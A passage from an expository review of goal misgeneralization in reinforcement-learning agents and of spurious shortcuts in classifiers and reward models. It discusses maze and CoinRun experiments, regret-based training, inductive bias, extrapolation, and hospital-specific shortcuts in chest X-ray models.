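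Following the proxy may also have lost the agent less reward in the maze than in CoinRun. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin and stays at the end gets no reward. A maze agent that goes to the corner first can still find cheese a few squares away after a short search. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 0.1%, and a ten-step delay reduces it by about 1%. If so, a small corner region produces many levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy, but following the proxy loses little reward in each.

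The two research groups also used different learning algorithms. Shah and colleagues' CoinRun agent had memory and trained on up to about 100 million generated levels, while the maze agent had no memory and normally trained on 100,000. Any of these differences could have helped the CoinRun agent generalize.

### Proxies that were only partly correlated with reward

Before the researchers moved the goal, going to the end of the level or to the corner always led to it. Langosco and colleagues also built a task, Keys and Chests, in which the proxy, collecting keys, was an imperfect guide to the reward even during training. The agent explores a maze and picks up keys. If it has a key when it reaches a chest, the chest opens and uses up the key. Only opening chests earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

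For example, suppose a training maze has 3 keys and 6 chests. Each key lets the agent open one chest, so it can open at most 3. Collecting keys is therefore a good strategy, although an agent that collected every key and opened no chests would earn nothing. In a test maze with 6 keys and 3 chests, 3 of the keys are useless.

The trained agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than it earned a reward.

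In every training maze, an agent that collected keys but ignored the chests would have missed out on reward. But it would have lost little reward by valuing keys too highly, because keys were scarce and nearly all of them were useful. So even when a proxy is imperfectly correlated with reward, training may not remove it if the agent loses little reward by pursuing it.

Shah and colleagues describe a similar case in a grid world with apples, monsters and shields. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses a point when a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. Shields earn no points and are useless once the monsters are gone.

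One group of agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, but this group kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, when collecting shields meant collecting fewer apples, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

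### Training on the levels where the agent loses most

If levels that distinguish the goal from its proxy are rare, ordinary training may not give them enough weight. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one level out of 10,000, and an agent that always goes to the corner loses the full reward of 1 in that level. Its average loss is only 0.0001, so training may stop while the agent still has the wrong goal.

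Abdel Sadek and colleagues address this by focusing on regret, the difference between the best achievable return in a level and the return of the current policy:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V^R$ is again the expected return under the intended goal. An adversary, which in practice is part of the training program, chooses the distribution of levels $\Lambda$ with the highest regret for the current policy. Training then looks for the policy whose regret is smallest even against this choice:

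$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda)$$

In the example, the adversary would choose only the level with the moved cheese. The agent's average loss would rise from 0.0001 to 1, and it could reduce this loss only by learning to find the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best solution to this problem also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in deployment. The proof has three steps:

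1. The adversary can choose any distribution over the available levels, including the deployment distribution. The policy's regret in deployment is therefore no higher than its regret against the adversary.
2. If the policy can observe which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level and has zero regret everywhere. The best solution to the problem therefore has zero regret.
3. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this solution has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ against the adversary, and so at most $\varepsilon$ in deployment.

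This bound does not depend on how rare distinguishing levels are in the original training distribution. By contrast, the theorem on ordinary training described earlier allows a proxy-seeking policy whenever the share of distinguishing levels is at most $\varepsilon$.

The bound is weaker if the agent cannot observe everything about a level. For example, two levels may look identical but require different actions, so every policy has some regret in at least one of them. The adversary can then concentrate on these levels, and the agent gains nothing by reducing its regret elsewhere below that unavoidable amount.

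Choosing the levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret would not work. Every agent gets a return of zero in a maze where the cheese is walled off, so an adversary that minimizes return could keep choosing that maze even though the agent can learn nothing there. An adversary that maximizes regret has no reason to choose it, because the best achievable return is also zero and so the regret is zero. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested adversaries that minimized return, the agents did not become competent in any level.

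### How rare can the distinguishing levels be?

The experiments compared regret-based training with domain randomization over the same training distribution in three simple mazes. The share of levels that distinguished the goal from its proxy ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with additional tests at zero and 100%.

| Maze | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share at which the baseline learned the intended goal |
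|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese usually elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish usually apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Even when the baseline failed, the agents did well in ordinary levels. In distinguishing levels they went to the corner, took the dish or collected too many keys, so they were capable but had learned the wrong goal.

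Placing the cheese at random in 1% of mazes was not enough in Cheese in the Corner, although moving the coin in 2% of levels had helped greatly in CoinRun. The number of varied levels does not explain the difference. Based on the settings Abdel Sadek and colleagues list, the baseline trained on roughly 1.6 million mazes, so about 16,000 had randomly placed cheese at 1%, compared with about 2,000 CoinRun levels with a moved coin. The required share therefore depends on the task and the agent.

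Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two kinds of adversary. The simpler one keeps a collection of 4,096 levels for training. It regularly samples new levels from the training distribution, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest estimates. The second, called ACCEL, also makes random changes to the levels in its collection. In the main experiments, these changes could, for example, add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting position, but they never moved the cheese. ACCEL could therefore make many variants of a distinguishing level, but only after sampling one.

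To estimate regret, an adversary needs the best achievable return. One version computed this exactly by finding the shortest paths through the maze, which is possible only because the mazes are so simple. The more practical version used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in the level.

With exact regret, ACCEL was highly robust in all three mazes, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goal from its proxy. At that rate, the adversary would have sampled about 16 such levels during all of training in Cheese in the Corner. The weaker methods needed a larger share of these levels, but every regret-based method was robust in that maze at 1%, where the baseline failed.

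The researchers tested single agents in 122 versions of one maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Agents trained with more advanced methods generally coped with more positions, but even some successful agents did poorly when the cheese was in certain places.

Regret-based training did worse than the baseline in one case, when ACCEL used the practical regret estimate in Keys and Chests. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one, and currently averages one. Ignoring the discount for delay, its true regret is 2. The estimate compares its current return with its own best result, so it is zero, and the adversary has no incentive to select the level. Such underestimates are likely in mazes with few chests, where agents seldom achieve a high return by chance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL's greater flexibility made the problem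 worse by making it more susceptible to biased estimates than the simpler adversary was.

### What amplification still requires

If no available level distinguishes the goal from the proxy, the adversary cannot choose a level that exposes a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly. The theorem gives no guarantee for distinguishing levels at deployment in this case, because it covers only deployment levels that the adversary could have chosen.

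The training distribution need not contain distinguishing levels if the adversary can create them. In a further experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL move the cheese to a random place. ACCEL then filled its collection with distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralization even when the original training distribution contained none. The designers did not have to specify that the corner was a proxy goal, but they did have to let ACCEL move the cheese.

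The reward also has to be correct in the new levels. Suppose the designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the top left corner, because the cheese was always there. In the original mazes, this reward would be indistinguishable from a reward for reaching the cheese. After the cheese moved, an agent that went to it would get no reward and appear to have high regret. The adversary would then select these levels and train the agent to go to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases.

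## When training leaves a feature's role open, what decides how the model treats it?

If several solutions fit the training data equally well, inductive bias determines which one the model learns. Its many sources include the network's design, the encoding of the input, the random starting weights and the order of training. Designers could rely on this bias if it usually favoured the intended feature, or if they could at least predict what it would favour.

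### The yellow gem and the red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and placed the line at random so that the agent could not use location as a proxy. The goal was always both yellow and a line, so going to the yellow object and going to the line earned the same reward. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem).

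Such agents may prefer colour to shape, perhaps because pixel values contain colour directly, while a network has to learn to recognize shapes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this explanation in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training over 1,000 agents and testing them in more than 10 million episodes.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the original comparison was uneven. The game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels for the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. The two yellows also differed slightly. They therefore built a simpler maze with pure colours and no dead ends, and trained 100 agents in it to reach a yellow line. The runs differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the training mazes.

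| Object shown alongside a yellow gem | Behaviour of the 100 agents |
|---|---|
| Red line | Most strongly preferred the gem, several had no preference |
| Green line | Many preferred the line, others the gem |
| Blue line | Some no longer navigated competently |

The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line using the red grid alone or the green grid alone, and both work equally well in training. An agent that uses the red grid can detect a yellow gem but not a green line, so it goes to the gem. Both objects show up in the green grid, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the agents using this grid were the ones that preferred the green line.

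They suspected that the red line's results were so one-sided because the background textures were unevenly spread across the three grids. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. The backgrounds apparently influenced which goal the agents learned, even though the reward did not depend on them.

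The colour grids only partly explain the agents' preferences. An agent's preference between the green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A developer who trained and tested a few agents would probably never see one like it. But real images rarely contain pure colours, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek expect that more complex agents might show a genuine preference between colour and shape.

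### Two proxies from one training run

Different parts of a single agent can also learn different proxies. Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents with an actor-critic method, in which the actor chooses moves and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor, so one might expect both to learn the same goal.

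To find out what the critic had learned, the researchers compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They also calculated which pixels affected the estimate most, and the wall at the end stood out at least as much as the coin.

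They then let the agent walk through the end wall. It passed through and kept going right 100% of the time (n = 114), even though in a typical episode the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall. If the actor had shared the critic's proxy, the agent would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it.

The wall is solid in training, so "move right" and "go to the wall" lead to the same place. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases. This may be partly because their tasks differ. The critic has to predict how soon the reward will come, and the end wall is a good cue for that. The actor only has to choose a move, and moving right is nearly always correct.

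A developer who inspected only this critic would therefore have misjudged where the agent was heading. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true values.

### Can designers predict the bias?

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's goals from its training history. They trained 298 agents using over 100 training pipelines, each with one or two stages. In each stage, the agent learned to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape in randomly generated mazes, sometimes with a distractor object present. They then placed each agent in 276 test environments, one for each pair of 24 objects, and recorded over 100 episodes which object it reached first. Some objects had shapes that no agent had seen in training.

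The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour, the reverse of the gem result, but the balance depended on the particular shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and cared only weakly about diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of all the colours and shapes. Both research groups used mazes and convolutional networks, a common design for images, but their network architectures, image resolutions and objects differed. No experiment has shown which of these differences reversed the preference.

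Earlier training also affected which features the agents valued. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds after the second stage, although neither feature earned a reward in that stage. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross.

Some of these patterns are consistent with simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to settle on simple rules that fit the data. Langosco and colleagues similarly expect proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal. A related factor is a feature's availability, or how easily the network can extract it from the input. Brown and Young compare their results to gradient starvation, in which easily learned features dominate the training updates and so suppress the learning of other features. They also cite work suggesting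 that much longer training might weaken such effects. But if a proxy is perfectly tied to the intended goal in the training data, longer training provides no evidence against the proxy. Simplicity and availability also depend on the encoding, as the colour grids show, so a designer cannot judge them by how simple a feature looks to a person.

### A model of how agents come to value features

To predict the preferences, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the 4.8 million parameters of the real network with ten numbers, $w$, and simulates how training would change them. The value of an object is

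$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

where $\phi$ lists the object's colour and shape, and the matrix $S$ controls how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. In an environment with a single object, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is $e^v/(1+e^v)$. Simulated training raises the goal's value towards a fixed level.

For a red cross, this determines only the combined value of "red" and "cross", much as the data in the earlier linear example determined only a sum of two parameters. $S$ determines how that value is divided between the two. The table shows the division the fitted matrix gives if the simulated agent starts with no preferences and each stage runs until the goal's value reaches the fixed level.

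| Simulated training | Value from colour | Value from shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 33% | 67% |
| Red diamond | 56% | 44% |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 75% | 25% |

The last row shows how the value is divided for a red cross. After training on the red diamond, "red" already supplies much of the value required for the new goal, so the agent learns less about crosses. The model therefore reproduces the order effect that Brown and Young observed in the real agents.

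They measured the model's errors with the KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted and observed frequencies match exactly.

| Prediction method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Model using only the last training stage | 0.204 |
| Model ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 |
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Separate scores fitted to each agent's observed choices | 0.092 |

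The full model is much better than guessing, and leaving out the earlier training stage makes it clearly worse. The order of the stages matters little on average but has a large effect in some cases.

The model correctly predicted which object an agent would prefer in 87.71% of the pairs that were not close to a tie, or 79.03% when Brown and Young left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Both figures come from the data they used to fit the model, but overfitting is probably not a serious problem because the average error on held-out pipelines was only 0.153. A model fitted only to one-stage training also predicted the results of two-stage training fairly well, with an error of 0.185 compared with 0.378 for guessing.

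These predictions all concern one kind of maze and one set of colours and shapes. The matrix $S$ has no entry for features that Brown and Young did not include, such as an object's position, so the model could not have predicted the CoinRun result. Brown and Young also used a single network design and learning algorithm, and trained each agent with only one random seed. The gem experiments suggest that another seed could have given some agents different preferences.

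### Values that never occurred in training

If a feature was constant during training, deployment can bring values of it that the network has never processed. For example, a robot trained under one lamp may encounter much brighter light. Researchers have found that the network's outputs can then drift towards a constant or grow without limit.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) observed the drift towards a constant in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. As images and texts became less familiar, a network's output often approached the best single answer it could have given without using the input. For example, if 10% of the training images showed cars, a classifier would give "car" a probability of about 10% for a very unfamiliar image. They found this pattern across eight datasets and three loss functions, in both convolutional networks and transformers.

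Their explanation is that training adapts each layer to patterns in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns less well, so the signal weakens as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mainly on the network's constant terms, which tend to produce the single answer that would be best if the network ignored the input.

A robot that had learned to ignore the table's colour would still find the cup when the table turned black. If it instead always points to the average position of the cups in training, it is not invariant to the colour.

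A constant answer can still be useful if it is cautious. Kang and colleagues trained a model to predict rewards of 1 for a correct classification, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class gives an average reward of −3.5, so the best constant answer is to abstain. The model abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while an ordinary classifier almost never did. Kang and colleagues left reinforcement learning methods such as policy gradients to future work. The drift toward a constant answer may give little protection against proxy goals, because a level with a moved coin contains only familiar objects.

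There were exceptions even among images. A model trained to estimate people's ages drifted towards the constant when the researchers blurred the faces, but moved away from it when they added speckled noise, predicting higher ages for noisier faces. This may be because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The model apparently treated the noise as a feature it already used, rather than ignoring it or falling back on a default answer.

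Other networks produce extreme outputs. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) analysed infinitely wide networks, a common theoretical simplification, and proved that for a broad class of designs, some training datasets make the average output grow without limit as the input moves away from the data. Adding a single layer normalization, which rescales the values inside the network, prevents this for every finite dataset. In small experiments with ordinary networks, outputs continued the trend at the edge of the training data when there was no normalization, but quickly levelled off when there was.

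The guarantee depends on the training process as well as the network's design. Ziomek and colleagues also proved that networks with layer normalization can minimize the training loss and still have unbounded outputs outside the training data.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, show how much can depend on the activation function, the simple nonlinear function that each unit in a network applies. They trained three networks to compute $x^2$ for values of $x$ between −3 and 3. All three fitted this range almost exactly but diverged outside it:

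- A network with ReLU units, which are flat on one side of a threshold and straight on the other, continues in a straight line. With a slope of about 6 at the edge, it predicts roughly 27 at $x = 6$, where the true value is 36.
- A network with sigmoid units, which level off in both directions, approached about 20 on one side and 23 on the other.
- A network with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, grew roughly linearly on both sides.

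A single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens on the other, but a network usually contains units that grow in each direction, so its output grows in both. This happened in 14 of 15 networks that Rocha and colleagues trained. Predicting the behaviour therefore requires considering how the trained units combine, as well as knowing the activation function.

According to Rocha and colleagues, the findings on drift and growth apply to different kinds of network. Output probabilities cannot grow without limit, and normalization layers restrict the values inside a network. A network without normalization layers that predicts an unrestricted number has neither limit.

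In the $x^2$ example, $x$ varied in training, so the networks had a trend to continue, but a constant feature provides no trend. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) describes a related weakness, in which a network receives only "weak or ambiguous corrections" along directions that the training data never covered. The network's response to a new value can then depend on its starting weights, the regularization and any resemblance between the new value and features that did vary.

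### Can designers trust the bias?

One optimistic view is that inductive bias often favours the intended feature, which partly explains why neural networks work at all. Some evidence supports this. A ReLU network can learn $|x|$ from a limited range and extend it correctly far beyond the data, because both the function and the network's outputs are made up of straight lines. In CoinRun, one agent trained with coins in the last fifth of each level learned to collect them anywhere.

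But a bias helps only if it matches what the designer wants, and training on a yellow line does not indicate whether the designer wants yellow objects or lines. An agent that prefers shape would fail if the designer wanted yellow objects. Environment inference failed for the same reason when colour was the invariant feature.

The experiments also give little reason to expect a stable bias that designers could learn once and rely on. Agents preferred colour in one set of mazes and shape in another, and changing only the random seed could change an agent's preference. Brown and Young's model shows that the bias is not arbitrary within a familiar setting, but they had to fit the model to the behaviour of many trained agents.

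To measure the bias, researchers also need tests that separate the features, such as a maze with a yellow gem and a red line. A designer who can build these tests and knows which object is correct can usually add similar cases to the training data. The tests are still useful for checking an agent before deployment, but the designer has to run them on the exact agent being deployed, because retraining with another seed could change the result.

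## Can designers foresee which correlates are spurious?

A designer who suspects that an agent might head for the end of the level instead of the coin can move the coin in some training levels. But the designer first has to think of the end of the level as a possible proxy. One argument holds that designers cannot do this reliably:

1. Designers can deliberately vary only the factors they can name and change.
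2. Nobody has a complete list of the features that might correlate with the label or reward.
3. Designers will therefore miss some spurious correlates, and training will leave those unvaried.

The first premise is almost true by definition, but it covers only deliberate variation. Factors that nobody named can also vary through random disturbances or across a broad dataset.

The second premise is plausible too. Researchers often use "shortcut" to mean a decision rule based on a spurious correlate. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for reducing reliance on several shortcuts at once, notes that images may contain shortcuts besides the familiar watermarks, backgrounds and textures. Lin and colleagues showed that an algorithm cannot in general identify all the others from the pooled training data alone.

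The conclusion matters in practice only if the missed features do harm. A feature does harm only if it predicts the label in training, the model relies on it, and its relation to the label changes in deployment. Several documented cases meet all three conditions.

### Chest X-rays that revealed their hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from three sources: the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and Indiana University's hospital network. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

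They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the combined test set. When the network was tested on each hospital separately, where knowing the hospital does not help, it scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on NIH images.

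Another network correctly identified the hospital for over 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because in a sample of NIH images, the network could identify it with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 of the 49 regions in an average image.

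To test whether differences in disease rates encouraged this shortcut, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
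| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did on images from elsewhere. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the images from there showed pneumonia, but the widening gap fits the explanation.

An expert could have listed the hospital as a correlate beforehand, since hospitals treat different patients and use different equipment. Some differences within a hospital were harder to foresee. At Mount Sinai, a network made no errors in distinguishing X-rays taken with portable scanners on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. Zech and colleagues discovered only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency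 images in inverted colours. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so a network could also use the scanner type as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

### The same problem in COVID-19 detectors

Two years later, developers training networks to detect COVID-19 often took all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another, which made the source a tied feature. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this design with 408 positive images from publications and websites and a pool of 112,120 X-rays from the NIH. Their networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

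To find the cause, the researchers mapped which parts of each image influenced the prediction and trained generative networks to make negative images resemble positive ones and vice versa. Both methods pointed to the left and right markers and to the edges of the image, which reflect how the patient was positioned. As a check, they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. This changed the prediction more than swapping random patches of the same size.

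An expert could have listed the markers, because Zech and colleagues had already described them. Despite this published warning, developers built datasets in which the source determined the label.

DeGrave and colleagues also made a wrong prediction. They expected fewer shortcuts in a dataset whose positive and negative images came from a single region, so they built one from the Valencia images. Networks trained on it still did well on images from the same dataset and poorly on images from elsewhere.

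### Length, jargon and flattery in reward models

Developers of language models use reward models to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. If the answers people chose also tended to be longer, or to agree with the user, a reward model can learn to favour length or agreement for its own sake.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines five such properties: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and vagueness. For length, structure and jargon, the researchers took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different chatbots. They generated pairs of answers meant to differ in the chosen property and compared the reward models' preferences with people's.

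The reward models' preferences differed from human judgment on all five properties. This miscalibration measured over 50% for vagueness and jargon but only about 15% for structure. Language models used as judges were also miscalibrated, most of all on length and vagueness.

An editor could have listed most of these properties beforehand, since padding, jargon and vagueness are familiar faults in writing. But the experiment tested only properties that the researchers had already named, so it could not have revealed any others. The low figure for structure suggests that a preference for form is not always a mistake, since people liked structured answers too. Whether a reward model should share that preference depends on what the developer wants.

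### Only discovered shortcuts can be counted

Researchers can count only the shortcuts that someone has discovered, so these cases do not show how often designers miss a spurious correlate. Researchers usually discover a shortcut only when performance drops on new data or when they already suspect a particular feature.

Some shortcuts cause no such drop. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam equally well in familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both places, a network that relies on it will pass an external test. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that detects the tube may do well at many hospitals but miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

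The published record is also biased in the other direction, because a designer who foresees a shortcut and removes it before training has no failure to report. The record therefore supports the claim that designers sometimes miss important correlates, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often.

Testing has the same limitation. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), evaluations mainly confirm that a model avoids specific known shortcuts, without establishing that it uses meaningful features instead.

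### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

A designer who finds only some of the shortcuts may make the model more dependent on the rest. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset to test this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. Each picture also has a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of training pictures.

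The table compares ordinary training with a method that concentrates on whichever group of images has the highest loss. That method needs labels for the shortcuts to form the groups. Each figure is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to images distributed as in training.

| Training | Only background mismatched | Only object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
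| With background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| With object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| With both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Labelling one shortcut reduced the model's reliance on it but roughly doubled the loss from the other shortcut. Environment inference, which needs no labels, had the same problem. After one pass through the data, its preliminary model relied mainly on the background, and the final model's loss from mismatched objects rose to 24.7 points. After two passes, the preliminary model used the object more, and the final model's loss from mismatched backgrounds rose to 21.5 points.

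Li and colleagues also discovered a shortcut in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory. Maps of the image regions that influenced a standard network's predictions showed that it used the watermark to recognize cartons. When they added a similar watermark to every test picture, the network's accuracy over all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. An expert might have listed watermarks as a possible shortcut, but would probably have had to look at the carton pictures to suspect a link between watermarks and cartons.

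Later work has partly explained why shortcuts interact. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses a simplified linear model in which the intended feature and each shortcut have a certain strength. The model classifies an input correctly if the following sum is positive:

$$M = s_{\text{intended}} + \sum_{\text{matching}} s_j - \sum_{\text{mismatched}} s_j$$

Here $s_j$ is the strength of shortcut $j$. If the designer fully randomizes a shortcut in training, it drops out of the sum.

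Suppose the intended feature has a strength of 1, and the background and the object each have a strength of 2. For a car with a mismatched background and a matching object, the sum is 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, so the model is right. If the designer randomizes only the object, the model loses the term that was offsetting the misleading background, so the sum becomes 1 − 2 = −1 and the model is wrong. When both shortcuts are mismatched, the same change improves the sum from −3 to −1. In Li and colleagues' results, accuracy likewise rose on images where both were mismatched and fell in one of the other groups.

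The same rule limits the foreseeability argument. If the intended feature had a strength of 3, randomizing either shortcut alone would leave a sum of at least 3 − 2 = 1, and the model would always be right. A designer can therefore miss some shortcuts without harm if the intended feature outweighs all the missed ones combined.

Handling known shortcuts does not protect a model from unknown ones. Alavi added eight artificial shortcuts, such as coloured borders, to photographs of cats and dogs, and randomized four of them in training. Accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 percentage points on images where only the other four were misleading.

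Alavi's work is a single-author preprint, and Alavi discloses that AI tools helped develop the theory, design and run the experiments, and write the text. The results agree with those of Li and colleagues but need independent replication. It is still unclear how shortcuts interact in less controlled settings, and *MiMu* leaves that question to future research.

### The case for foresight

Designers can sometimes use a causal diagram, which shows which variables influence which, to reduce a long list of correlates to a few common causes. In the pneumonia data, the hospital influences both the appearance of an image and the chance that the patient is ill. Any trace of the hospital will predict the disease, whether it is a metal token, the image compression or something nobody has noticed. A designer who lists "hospital" can break the link between all of these traces and the disease by equalizing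 disease rates across hospitals. When Zech and colleagues did this, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals almost disappeared.

The diagram still has to include the right causes. Equalizing disease rates between hospitals would not remove a link between departments within one hospital. DeGrave and colleagues' experience with a single region shows that a plausible choice can fail.

Expertise can also identify irrelevant factors and improve the data. Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, notes that designers of reinforcement learning systems vary textures, lighting and camera positions because they know that these do not affect the physical state. In medicine, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each detect one kind of shortcut. If such a classifier can tell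 positive from negative X-rays, the dataset contains that shortcut. The classifiers detected shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This supports the value of expertise, although the test covered only a few datasets and only the kinds of shortcut the classifiers were built to detect.

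Software can help experts choose which images to check. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents a tool that gathers statistics on a dataset before training and suggests a subset for manual review. Such a review might have revealed Mount Sinai's inverted colours earlier.

Researchers can also look for failures with synthetic images. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, describe experiments that change one factor, such as fog or lighting, and keep everything else fixed, so any change in accuracy is due to that factor. But the researcher still has to choose the factor, and the result is only as reliable as the simulation. Hofmeijer and colleagues conclude that anticipating which variations a model will meet in deployment remains difficult, and that some may be inherently unpredictable.

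With broad training data, designers do not need to list the spurious correlates in advance. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that adding even a few real images to a synthetic training set can greatly improve an object detector. This may be because real images lack the simulator's artefacts, so shortcuts based on those artefacts fail on the real images, even if nobody has identified the artefacts.

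The carton watermark shows that broader training data can reduce reliance on a spurious feature without eliminating it. Li and colleagues tested several versions of CLIP, a model trained on at least hundreds of millions of web images. The watermark reduced CLIP's overall accuracy by only 4 to 5 points, compared with 26.7 for the standard network. But CLIP's accuracy on cartons still rose by 12 to 16 points when the watermark was present, which suggests that it had learned the same association. They also found watermarked cartons in one of the web collections used to train CLIP. If a correlation is common across the web, collecting more web images would not remove it.

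### Can software discover the shortcuts?

Alavi tested a method called PEEL that automates part of the search:

1. The designer supplies a list of possible edits, such as replacing the background.
2. The program applies each edit and measures how much the model's output changes, compared with edits known to be irrelevant.
3. It audits a sample of the edits that matter, and discards any type that often changes the correct answer.
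4. It retrains the model on edited images and repeats the search until no edit has an unusual effect.

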